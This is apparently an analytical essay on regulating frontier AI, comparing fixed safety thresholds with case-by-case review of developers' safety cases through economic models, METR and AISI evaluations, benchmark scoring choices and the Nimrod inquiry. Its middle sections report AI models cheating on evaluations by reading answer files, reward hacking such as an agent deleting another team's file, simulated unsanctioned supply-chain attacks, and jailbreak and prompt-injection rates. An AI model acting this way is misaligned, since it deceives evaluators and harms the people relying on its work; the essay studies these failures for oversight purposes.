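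A regulator who saw only whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two would have recorded the same result for 1.97 as for 1.2. METR could see that the evidence didn't settle whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. But the threshold also helped METR, which would have found it harder to show that the public version was misleading if Anthropic had said only that research was "significantly faster".

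Far less of this information reached the public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR was still able to publish a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

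METR therefore learned a great deal from the case-by-case review, but other readers have to take much of the review's conclusion on trust. A test result under a common threshold would be less informative, but outsiders could check it more easily if the regulator published the method and the scores.

### When a rule is worth its cost

METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or a little over six person-months, to study one risk at one company. Reviewing every risk at every developer this closely would be expensive.

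Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, analysed this kind of cost in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers who write a rule work out what the law requires before anyone acts, while those who write a standard, such as "take reasonable care", leave much of that work to whoever judges each case later. A rule takes more work to write and less to apply, so it suits situations that come up often and resemble one another. A uniform threshold is a rule, and case-by-case review applies a standard.

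In a simple version of the model, a rule costs *F* to write and *r* to apply to each case, while a case-by-case verdict costs *s*. For *n* cases, the rule costs *F* + *rn* and case-by-case review costs *sn*, so the rule is cheaper once *n* exceeds *F*/(*s* − *r*).

Suppose a regulator needs 24 person-months to write a threshold and two to apply it to each model, while a full review of one safety case takes eight. Each use of the threshold saves six person-months, so the regulator recovers the time spent writing it after four cases (24 ÷ 6). But if new models make the threshold outdated after three cases, it will have saved only 18 person-months, and the regulator will have to write another.

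| Number of cases | Case-by-case review | Rule that lasts | Rule rewritten after every three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 56 |
| 6 | 48 | 36 | 60 |
| 12 | 96 | 48 | 120 |

*Total cost in person-months (invented figures).*

If every rewrite takes the full 24 person-months, the rule never becomes less work than case-by-case review, because it saves only 18 person-months of reviewing over each set of three cases. If the regulator can revise the old rule in 12 person-months each time, however, every later set of three cases saves six person-months overall, and the rule's total workload stays lower from the eleventh case on. The comparison therefore depends on how much of an old threshold the regulator can reuse. The regulator could also save money by continuing to apply the outdated rule, but it would then get wrong answers.

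The model's result is uncertain for frontier AI, which combines many cases with fast change. If a few developers each release several models a year, a regulator would soon face more than four cases. But Anthropic's models already score so close to the maximum on its best task-based tests of automated research that the tests can't show further progress. A threshold based on such a test might stay useful for only a few cases.

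Kaplow also counted the costs to the people who have to comply. They can look up a rule, but under a standard they each have to predict what will satisfy the judge. Buhl and colleagues agree that rules are often cheaper for developers. But case-by-case review may become cheaper over time, because early verdicts can serve as precedents for later ones. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use what they learn from the most advanced models to write rules for less advanced ones.

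### Who chooses the evidence

The main objection to case-by-case review is that the developer selects the evidence. The developer knows which tests it ran and which went badly, and it writes the safety case to win approval. The reviewer may also lean towards the conclusion the developer argues for.

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release shows how much a reviewer can depend on the developer. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, so readers could take it into account.

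A developer can't gain by hiding bad results if the reviewer notices their absence and assumes the worst. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) when this works. In his model, a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it to a buyer, and can stay silent but can't lie. A sceptical buyer would take silence as a sign of the lowest possible quality, so the seller would do best to reveal the truth.

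Suppose a reviewer knows that B has tested how long its safeguards last, and that the result was 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 hours, each equally likely. If B reports nothing, the reviewer might start by assuming the average, 150 hours. But B would have reported a result of 200 or 250, because either is better than that assumption. That leaves 50, 100 and 150, which average 100, so B would also have reported 150. The remaining two results average 75, so B would have reported 100 as well. The reviewer concludes that the result was 50 hours, and B gains nothing by hiding it.

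This reasoning fails if the reviewer doesn't know whether B ran the test. Suppose there is an even chance that B never ran it, in which case the reviewer's best guess is still that the safeguards last 150 hours. B's best strategy is then to report a result of 150 hours or more and hide a result of 50 or 100. If B is silent, the reviewer has to weigh the chance that there was no test against the chance that B is hiding a poor result, which gives an average estimate of about 129 hours. If the safeguards last only 50 hours, B gets credit for more than twice their strength by staying silent.

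AI reviewers can ask about 212 benchmark results they have been shown, but it is often much harder to ask about a 213th that nobody has mentioned. They can request more evidence, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic supplied further non-public information in writing and in conversation. An embedded evaluator with continuing, employee-like access might also hear about tests the developer had left out.

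Milgrom's result also fails when a developer has other reasons for staying silent. METR's table listed the kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed, so readers knew the evidence existed. But they couldn't assume its removal was bad news about safety, because Anthropic would also want to hide good results that could help its rivals.

A common threshold largely avoids this problem because every developer must run the same test and report the result. A case-by-case reviewer could get some of the same protection by making developers register each safety test before they run it. Developers could still choose their own methods, but the reviewer would know which results were missing. If B registered its test and then reported nothing, the reviewer could go back to assuming 50 hours.

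## Can safety arguments from different developers be compared?

Knowing about every test B has run doesn't tell a reviewer whether B's model is safer than A's. With that comparison, regulators could rank developers, send their few expert reviewers to the riskiest ones, and spot any whose practices are unusual. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, wants the office that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models to track which companies are consistent outliers in their safety decisions, and why. Developers could also learn from comparisons. If one company's filters stop an attack that gets past everyone else's, the others know that a fix exists.

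Comparison can also keep standards from slipping. Suppose a reviewer accepts a weak safety case from developer C. A and B now know how little approval requires, and they have a commercial reason to do no more. If the reviewer can't compare the three cases, it may not notice that C's was the weakest until A and B have copied it.

### Judging a firm by its peers

Economists have studied a similar problem in monopoly regulation. A regulator that sets a monopoly's price usually doesn't know how cheaply the firm could operate, and if the price covers whatever the firm spends, the firm has little reason to cut costs. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed making each firm's price depend on the costs of identical firms.

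Suppose three hospitals spend $10,000, $11,000 and $12,000 on the same operation, and an insurer pays each one the average of what the other two spend. The most expensive hospital receives $10,500 and loses $1,500 on every operation. If it cuts its costs to $10,000, it still receives $10,500 and makes $500. A hospital's own savings never reduce its payment, so it keeps all of them. Shleifer showed that firms under such a scheme would cut costs by the socially efficient amount. He thought Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, already paid hospitals in a very similar way.

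An AI regulator could use the same method. It may not know how long safeguards against biological misuse could be made to last, but it can ask why developer B's last 50 hours when those of four similar developers last 200. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards takes the same approach, since it consists of defences that some developers already use.

The method needs firms that are alike, or that differ in ways the regulator can observe and allow for. A hospital with sicker patients will spend more, and a payment rule that ignores this penalizes it for treating them. Similarly, an AI developer with a more capable model may attract more determined attackers, and so need stronger safeguards to be equally safe. The regulator also has to measure every firm on the same scale, which is easier to do for spending than for safety.

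Comparison also depends on firms not coordinating. There are few frontier developers, and they could drift towards the same low level of effort without agreeing to it, in which case comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. Even a perfect comparison measures a developer only against what its peers have achieved. If all of them have weak safeguards, the model with the best safeguards may still be too dangerous to release.

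### Two kinds of error

The best way to judge one developer may not be the best way to compare two, as a simple example with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers A and B each have a model with a true level of risk, measured in points, and the regulator can estimate these levels with either a common test or case-by-case review.

The test is wrong by 3 points in the same direction for both developers, perhaps because it leaves out a kind of dangerous work that both models could help with. Each developer's test result also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Case-by-case review has no shared error, but the reviewer's judgement of each developer has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. B has also slanted its safety case, so its model looks 2 points safer than it is. All the random errors are independent.

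The usual score for an estimate is its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Here it is the sum of the squared errors. For either developer alone, the test scores 3² + 1² = 10. Review has less error, scoring 2² = 4 for A and 2² + 2² = 8 for B. A regulator that only wants to know whether one model is safe enough should therefore choose review, even for the developer that slanted its case.

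The result reverses when the regulator wants to know how far apart A and B are. Subtracting one test score from the other cancels the test's shared error, leaving 1² + 1² = 2. Under case-by-case review, the noise in both verdicts and B's slant remain, giving 2² + 2² + 2² = 12.

If B's model is 2 points riskier than A's, and the random errors follow a bell curve, the test will rank the two in the wrong order about 8% of the time. Under case-by-case review, B's slant exactly offsets the difference, so the reviewer will rank them in the wrong order about half the time.

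The test loses this advantage if it suits some developers better than others. If its developer-specific error rises from 1 to 3, its comparison score becomes 3² + 3² = 18, which is worse than the score for review.

| Mean squared error | Common test | Case-by-case review | Common test that fits developers unequally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of A's model | 10 | 4 | 18 |
| Risk of B's model | 10 | 8 | 18 |
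| Difference between A and B | 2 | 12 | 18 |

*Illustrative figures. Lower is better.*

The break-even point is a developer-specific error of about 2.4. A regulator that wants to rank developers should therefore worry more about a test that is too easy for some developers than one that is too easy for all of them. For example, a time limit for expert attackers may work well for developers that rely on filters but badly for one that relies on vetting its customers.

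The model slightly understates how well case-by-case review compares developers, because it treats the reviewer's two errors as unrelated. If the same team reviews both cases and is generally lenient, some of that leniency will cancel out in the comparison, just as the test's shared error does. The developers' slants can also cancel out. If A had exaggerated as much as B, the comparison score would fall from 12 to 8, although the verdict on A alone would get worse.

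### When the same score means different things

The way a test is scored can favour some developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, reports four tests of whether the model can help with difficult laboratory work. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some biological questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. The company therefore gives a raw score and a second score that counts every refusal as a success.

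| Test | Raw score | Refusals counted as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge (know-how that experts rarely write down) | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

On three of the tests, Astra falls on the same side of the threshold however refusals are counted, but on the tacit knowledge test the counting rule decides the result. That test has 60 multiple-choice questions, and the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. The difference is 16 questions that Astra refused or did not fully answer. Leaving those questions out would give a third score of 38 out of 44, or 86%. A developer could defend any of the three scores, and only the lowest is below the threshold.

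Martino Lena describes OpenAI's rule as a choice between two possible errors, overestimating what a model can do or missing a dangerous ability. OpenAI chose the more cautious option and published both scores, so readers can redo the calculation. Its overall decision didn't depend on this one test. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as having reached its High level for biology, with three of the four adjusted scores above their thresholds.

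Counting refusals as successes works less well for comparing models. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that refuses more often scores higher and looks more dangerous. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to the safety training behind those refusals. The problem gets worse if developers use different rules. If developer A counted refusals as failures and developer B counted them as successes, they could test identical models and publish scores of 63% and 90%.

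For some tests of more advanced biological abilities, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which largely avoids the problem of refusals because it hasn't had the usual training to refuse. A regulator could require every developer to do this, but the helpful-only version may differ from the ordinary one in other ways. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, so OpenAI used the higher figure. If another developer published only its helpful-only score, its result would not be quite comparable with OpenAI's.

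The software that connects a model to a test can matter even more than the scoring rule. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar environments, and gave it 63% with one version of this software and 99% with another. A regulator that specifies the questions but not the software leaves a large part of the test to each developer. Requiring everyone to use the same version might also be unfair, because it may suit one company's models better than another's.

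Models can also distort their own results by cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks and audited each attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. Cheating changed the ranking because some models gained more from it than others. One model did not cheat at all, while cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold.

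This is the unequal error from the invented model, and giving every model the same instruction did not remove it. When Kouremetis added a strict warning against cheating, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four models, a warning made cheating more common. Producing the honest scores meant examining 1,518 attempts individually, so the common test needed much case-by-case work before it could rank the models properly.

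### Gray Swan's tracker

Most public data on AI safety comes from developers' own tests. At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched an alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which combines 17 benchmarks that the company writes and runs itself. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, or taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan tests each of 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Its main figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

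| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*Selected results from the tracker.*

These differences would be very hard to find by reading seven separate safety cases. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a spread that a regulator would miss if it ranked companies instead of models.

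The tracker is better at identifying outliers than at ranking the leaders. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Neon's score of 8.0%, and Neon's score is uncertain too. But an error of that size would not bring Grok 4.7 level with either model. If a regulator set a limit of 5%, chance could decide whether Opus 5.5 passed, while a limit of 30% would separate the models much more reliably.

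A low score also doesn't guarantee anything about other risks. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anyone who combined the benchmarks into one safety ranking would have to decide how much cheating matters compared with vulnerability to attack, and different weights could put different developers first.

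The reward hacking figure counts how many runs involved cheating, so an agent that takes a harmless shortcut and one that destroys a colleague's work can get the same score. It covers ordinary tasks and doesn't measure what a skilled attacker could do with the model, or whether the developer's monitoring would catch the agent in time. Gray Swan lists chemical, biological, manipulation and loss-of-control risks as catastrophic, but not cyberattacks or automated AI research, both of which have thresholds in some developers' safety frameworks.

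The tracker's tests of safeguards against weapons misuse need similar care. Gray Swan gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards and a 95% chance with Neon's. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since attackers learn from their failures and companies can ban them. The ranking may hold up, but a score for one attempt is weak evidence of whether either model is safe enough.

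Gray Swan's figures are also hard to combine with other people's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. Kouremetis found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and contrasted this with an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a hacking benchmark. These rates have different denominators. If a model attempts 100 tasks, passes 10 and cheats on five of those 10, it has cheated in 5% of its attempts but 50% of its passes.

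Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Anyone can download the results for each model and environment, which makes it easier to check whether one odd scenario is responsible for a model's rank.

### Unequal access for testers

Gray Swan can test a model that is already on sale, but comparing models before release requires the developers' cooperation. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before releasing it on 1 September 2026, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times said that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. METR and comparable US organisations did get access. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month but did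 not have Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI, by contrast, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra had made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had no pre-release result for Mythos 5.1 to compare with this one. A developer that cooperates can therefore have a worse public record than one that doesn't, even if its model is no more dangerous.

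The gap doesn't necessarily indicate a safety problem, and neither do Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings. Anthropic did not explain its decision, and TNW reported that British officials saw it as falling into line with the Trump administration.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, and that OpenAI might also withhold one. The institute still has some access to OpenAI's models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a new test in which a model has to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The institute ran the test only on three OpenAI models, so the results can show how OpenAI's models have changed, but not whether a rival's are more dangerous.

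Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote on X that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", TNW reported, and called for mandatory independent testing. Mandatory testing would fill the gaps, but results from different testers might still not be comparable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the British institute had more overall capacity than its US counterpart. If so, a model that only the Americans had tested might look safer because they had fewer people or less time to find its problems. Testers would at least need to publish how long they had, which version they used and whether its safeguards were on. In its December tests, the institute switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards, so a rival model tested with safeguards on would probably have looked less dangerous even if it was equally capable.

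## Do reviewers agree on the same safety argument?

Two reviewers can have the same access to a model, read the same safety case and still reach different verdicts. An experiment could directly measure how often this happens by having many qualified reviewers independently assess one safety case and counting how many accept it. Published experiments use few reviewers and mostly measure something narrower, such as whether two people find the same flaws.

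### Two reviewers, three safety cases

In the best-known study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two members of the research team independently marked faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. The cases covered flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing European airspace as a single system. The two reviewers then compared notes and agreed on which of their comments described genuine fallacies.

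| Safety case | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Single airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

*Fallacies that the reviewers agreed on afterwards. The number found by both follows from the other figures.*

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies (18%) were marked by both reviewers on the first pass. Some of the gap arose because the vertical spacing case used one weak inference 15 times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But counting that inference once leaves five or six shared fallacies out of 31, about the same proportion.

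So little overlap suggests that there were other flaws neither reviewer noticed. In the single airspace case, B found four of A's ten fallacies, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the fallacies, B's eight imply a total of about 20, six more than the pair found together. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate assumes that every fallacy is equally easy to spot. If some are harder, the true number is probably higher.

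The study is weaker evidence about verdicts, because neither reviewer had to accept or reject anything. It also had only two reviewers, neither an expert in air traffic or nuclear waste, and its purpose was to collect fallacies, not to measure consistency. The reviewers did agree that the argument for the waste store was the most convincing, so people who notice different flaws may still agree on which safety case is best.

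### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to make review less subjective by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. Typically the reviewer rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. One common fault was that the calculation hid missing or unfavourable evidence. A simple average can do this. If a reviewer has full confidence that a developer has dealt with 20 hazards and none that it has dealt with the 21st, the average is still 95%.

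Only two of the twelve methods came with empirical evidence. For one, its inventors, Cyra and Górski, had 31 master's students rate steps in arguments on a five-point scale, some of them twice. A student's two ratings of the same step typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. The method's formula differed from the students' ratings by 0.66 to 1.10 points, so it predicted a student's rating about as well as the student's own earlier rating did. As Graydon and Holloway point out, Cyra and Górski used the same data to set up and test the formula, and experienced assessors might be more consistent than students.

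The evidence for the other method was a survey of 21 safety experts. After a presentation, 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. These answers were expectations, and nobody measured whether the method improved accuracy.

### Narrow questions get more agreement

Recent studies in neighbouring fields suggest that agreement depends heavily on what reviewers have to decide. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged whether 18 reported defects in software specifications were genuine. Pairs of reviewers agreed 61% of the time on average, but chance alone would have produced about 55%. Kappa, a score that corrects for chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.13 here, or (0.61 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), partly because the reviewers disagreed about which behaviour a specification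 should preserve. When three reviewers in the same study answered a narrower question, whether each of 19 test probes was relevant, kappa was 0.77.

Written instructions also seem to help. For *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two doctoral students used a fixed scheme to sort 300 software test inputs into five categories. They agreed on 92% of the inputs, with a kappa of 0.82. Both could still have misread a problem in the same way, and the study notes that agreement does not establish correctness.

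*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a task closer to the work of an AI safety reviewer. Two assessors used a published rubric to score 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched 60% of the time and were within one point 97% of the time. In many of the hard cases, a document described a precaution, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but the assessors couldn't find anything that enforced it. A reviewer of developer B's plans for responding to new attacks would face the same difficulty.

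AI models may eventually do some of the reviewing. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using them to review assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. Human review is slow, and reviewers sometimes have to find the argument in hundreds of pages. A regulator could give the same model the same instructions for every developer, which might make verdicts more consistent. But copies of one model would probably miss the same problems, so agreement among three copies would be weaker evidence that a verdict is right than agreement among three people with different backgrounds.

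### The Nimrod safety case

Human reviewers can also agree for bad reasons. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in an area with no fire suppression system. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

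The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the defence ministry's Nimrod project team produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe, Hazard H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Three organisations therefore accepted the safety case, but two had barely examined it. According to the Review, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

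In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that nobody at the Nimrod fleet's base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. He said military safety cases in general were too long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and went through audits that checked the process more than the substance. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

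Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method. The Review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. It also recommended that the regulator and the armed services write these documents, keep them short and give maintenance staff and operators a major role. Haddon-Cave (2009) stated that the ministry accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues report that it has since rejected risk cases. For AI, anyone outside the developer would also struggle to write these documents, because the developer has most of the knowledge.

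### Is the method at fault?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a broader objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She was concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may not look hard for ways it could be dangerous. Leveson thought regulators could develop the same bias. A colleague summarised her view in a mailing-list exchange with Peter Ladkin, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), saying that a safety case leads the regulator to think like the people who wrote it when the regulator should be acting as their adversary. If so, several careful reviewers could agree and still miss the same danger.

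Ladkin doubted that the bias was so serious, asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf didn't suffer badly from it. But some supporters of safety cases take the objection seriously. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) called the risk of confirmation bias credible and the evidence for the method's value poor, though they rejected one of the critics' premises, that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

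Peter Wilkinson, who had worked on Britain's offshore safety regime after Piper Alpha, gave the strongest defence of safety cases. He accepted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014) that confirmation bias was a problem, but argued that established regimes deal with it by having the regulator challenge each case rigorously. He regarded Nimrod as a badly flawed version of the method. He argued that fixed rules also need evidence, because a regulator who writes one is in effect telling companies that following it will keep them safe. He found no support for Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries using safety cases had much higher accident rates.

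Wilkinson is right that Nimrod doesn't show what happens when a regulator challenges a safety case properly. But the ministry had an independent adviser, so the case nominally had the protection that defenders recommend. Regulators therefore need to check that reviewers have examined each case thoroughly. They could, for example, require each reviewer to publish their strongest objections and the developer's answers.

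Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, also blames poor practice, and proposes that safety case writers challenge their own argument at every step. They can answer each challenge by rebutting it, changing the design or the argument, giving further reasons for confidence, adding operating precautions or monitoring the system in use. In his example, an insulin pump's safety case covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, but experience with other pumps shows that patients can also have allergic reactions to the materials. The writers add that hazard to the list and must then argue that they have controlled it. They record every challenge, including those they rebutted, so a reviewer can see what they considered.

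Authors who already believe their system is safe may still choose easy objections. Hawkins therefore adds an independent review, which can happen several times during development. OpenAI's procedure for training runs goes further by requiring someone outside the training team to write the dissenting report.

Stating acceptance criteria could also make verdicts more consistent. The pump's safety argument begins by defining "adequately safe" as having reduced the risk of every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. That definition still leaves room for disagreement, so a regulator might also specify what evidence it needs and what reviewers should do when the evidence is unclear. The two security assessors settled ambiguous cases by giving the lower score. If a regulator adopted this rule, unclear evidence would count against developers, which would give them a reason to provide better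 evidence.

### Trying again with another reviewer

When reviewers are inconsistent and one acceptance is enough, a developer can raise its chance of passing by submitting the same safety case to several of them. Suppose a randomly chosen reviewer would accept developer C's borderline case with probability 0.3. If three reviewers judge it independently and the majority decides, C passes if exactly two accept (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189) or all three do (0.3³ = 0.027), a total probability of 0.216. If C can instead submit the case to three reviewers separately and needs only one acceptance, it passes unless all three reject it, so its probability of passing is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

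| Chance that one reviewer accepts | Chance that a majority of three accepts | Chance that at least one of three accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.271 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.973 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.999 |

A majority vote makes the verdict more likely to match what most reviewers think. Separate attempts raise every developer's chances, with the largest proportional increase for the weakest cases. Panels don't solve this problem if developers can keep trying. C would have about a 52% chance of passing at least one of three separate panels (1 − 0.784³), even though most reviewers would reject its case.

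A regulator wants developers to fix faults and come back, so it shouldn't ban resubmission outright. It could send the revised case to the same reviewers, with the earlier verdict and a list of changes. The reviewers could then check whether C had dealt with their objections or was just hoping for a more generous reading.

The right protection also depends on why the probability is 0.3. If every reviewer is unsure and accepts the case three times in ten, C gains from trying again but not from choosing its reviewer. If three in ten reviewers always accept it and the rest always refuse, C gains nothing by going back to the same reviewer, but it could pass every time if it knew which ones were lenient. Cyra and Górski's students changed their own ratings, and Greenwell's two reviewers noticed different things, so a regulator should probably expect some of both. Assigning reviewers at random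 would stop C from picking a lenient one, which matters even more if C also pays the reviewer.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge independently. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, as the Nimrod's reviewers did, a panel of three may be little better than one reviewer. If the regulator uses an AI reviewer and C can run the same model, C can test drafts in private until one passes, and the regulator will see only that draft.

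### How much a fixed threshold helps

A common threshold removes one important source of disagreement, because reviewers no longer have to decide how much safety is enough. If the rule requires safeguards to last 200 hours and B's last only 50, every reviewer should reach the same verdict. But testers still have to decide whether the clock stops when the attackers' software crashes, and whether getting half of a dangerous answer counts as breaking the safeguards. Two testers could decide differently and report different times for the same model.

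Reviewers may also disagree about a result that is close to the limit. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on industrial data analysis rather than safety, includes a check that a measuring system can distinguish at least five categories. When one result was 4.82, two of the three expert reviewers thought the shortfall was too small to rule out a directional analysis, and the third was undecided. A regulator could treat 4.82 as a fail, which would be consistent but would stop experts from deciding that a tiny shortfall doesn't matter.

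The Nimrod case shows another way that applying a rule can depend on judgement. A rule against approving any aircraft with an open catastrophic hazard would have stopped the sign-off in 2004, but the project team could still have satisfied the rule by rating hazard H73 "Tolerable", as it later did.

Developers can also exploit chance in a fixed test. Suppose B's safeguards last more than the required 200 hours in half of all tests. B passes a single test with probability 0.5, but if it can take three and submit the best result, its chance rises to 0.875. The regulator can prevent this by setting the number of tests in advance and averaging the results, which is much easier with hours than with reviewers' opinions.

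## Which approach is easier for companies to capture?

A reviewer might be lenient with developer C by chance, or because the reviewer has come to serve C's interests. Supporters of common thresholds argue that a company can influence one person's judgement more easily than a number that applies to everyone. The economics of capture partly supports them, although one of its classic examples involves fixed numbers.

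### Truck limits and hidden evidence

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly for their benefit. In the early 1930s, every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing the states, Stigler found that limits were higher where the average rail journey was longer, and trucks were less of a threat to railways on long journeys. For four-wheel trucks, an extra 100 miles in the average rail journey was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher, after allowing for road quality and the number of farm trucks.

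The same article also gives examples of case-by-case licensing. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not approved a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler's evidence therefore doesn't favour either design.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) makes a more direct argument for limiting reviewers' discretion. In its model, a regulatory agency may find evidence about a firm that the government can't observe itself. The agency can hide this evidence but can't forge it. The firm will offer the agency up to the value of the secret to keep it hidden, perhaps through the prospect of a job. To prevent this, the government can reward the agency for reporting the evidence or make less depend on the report.

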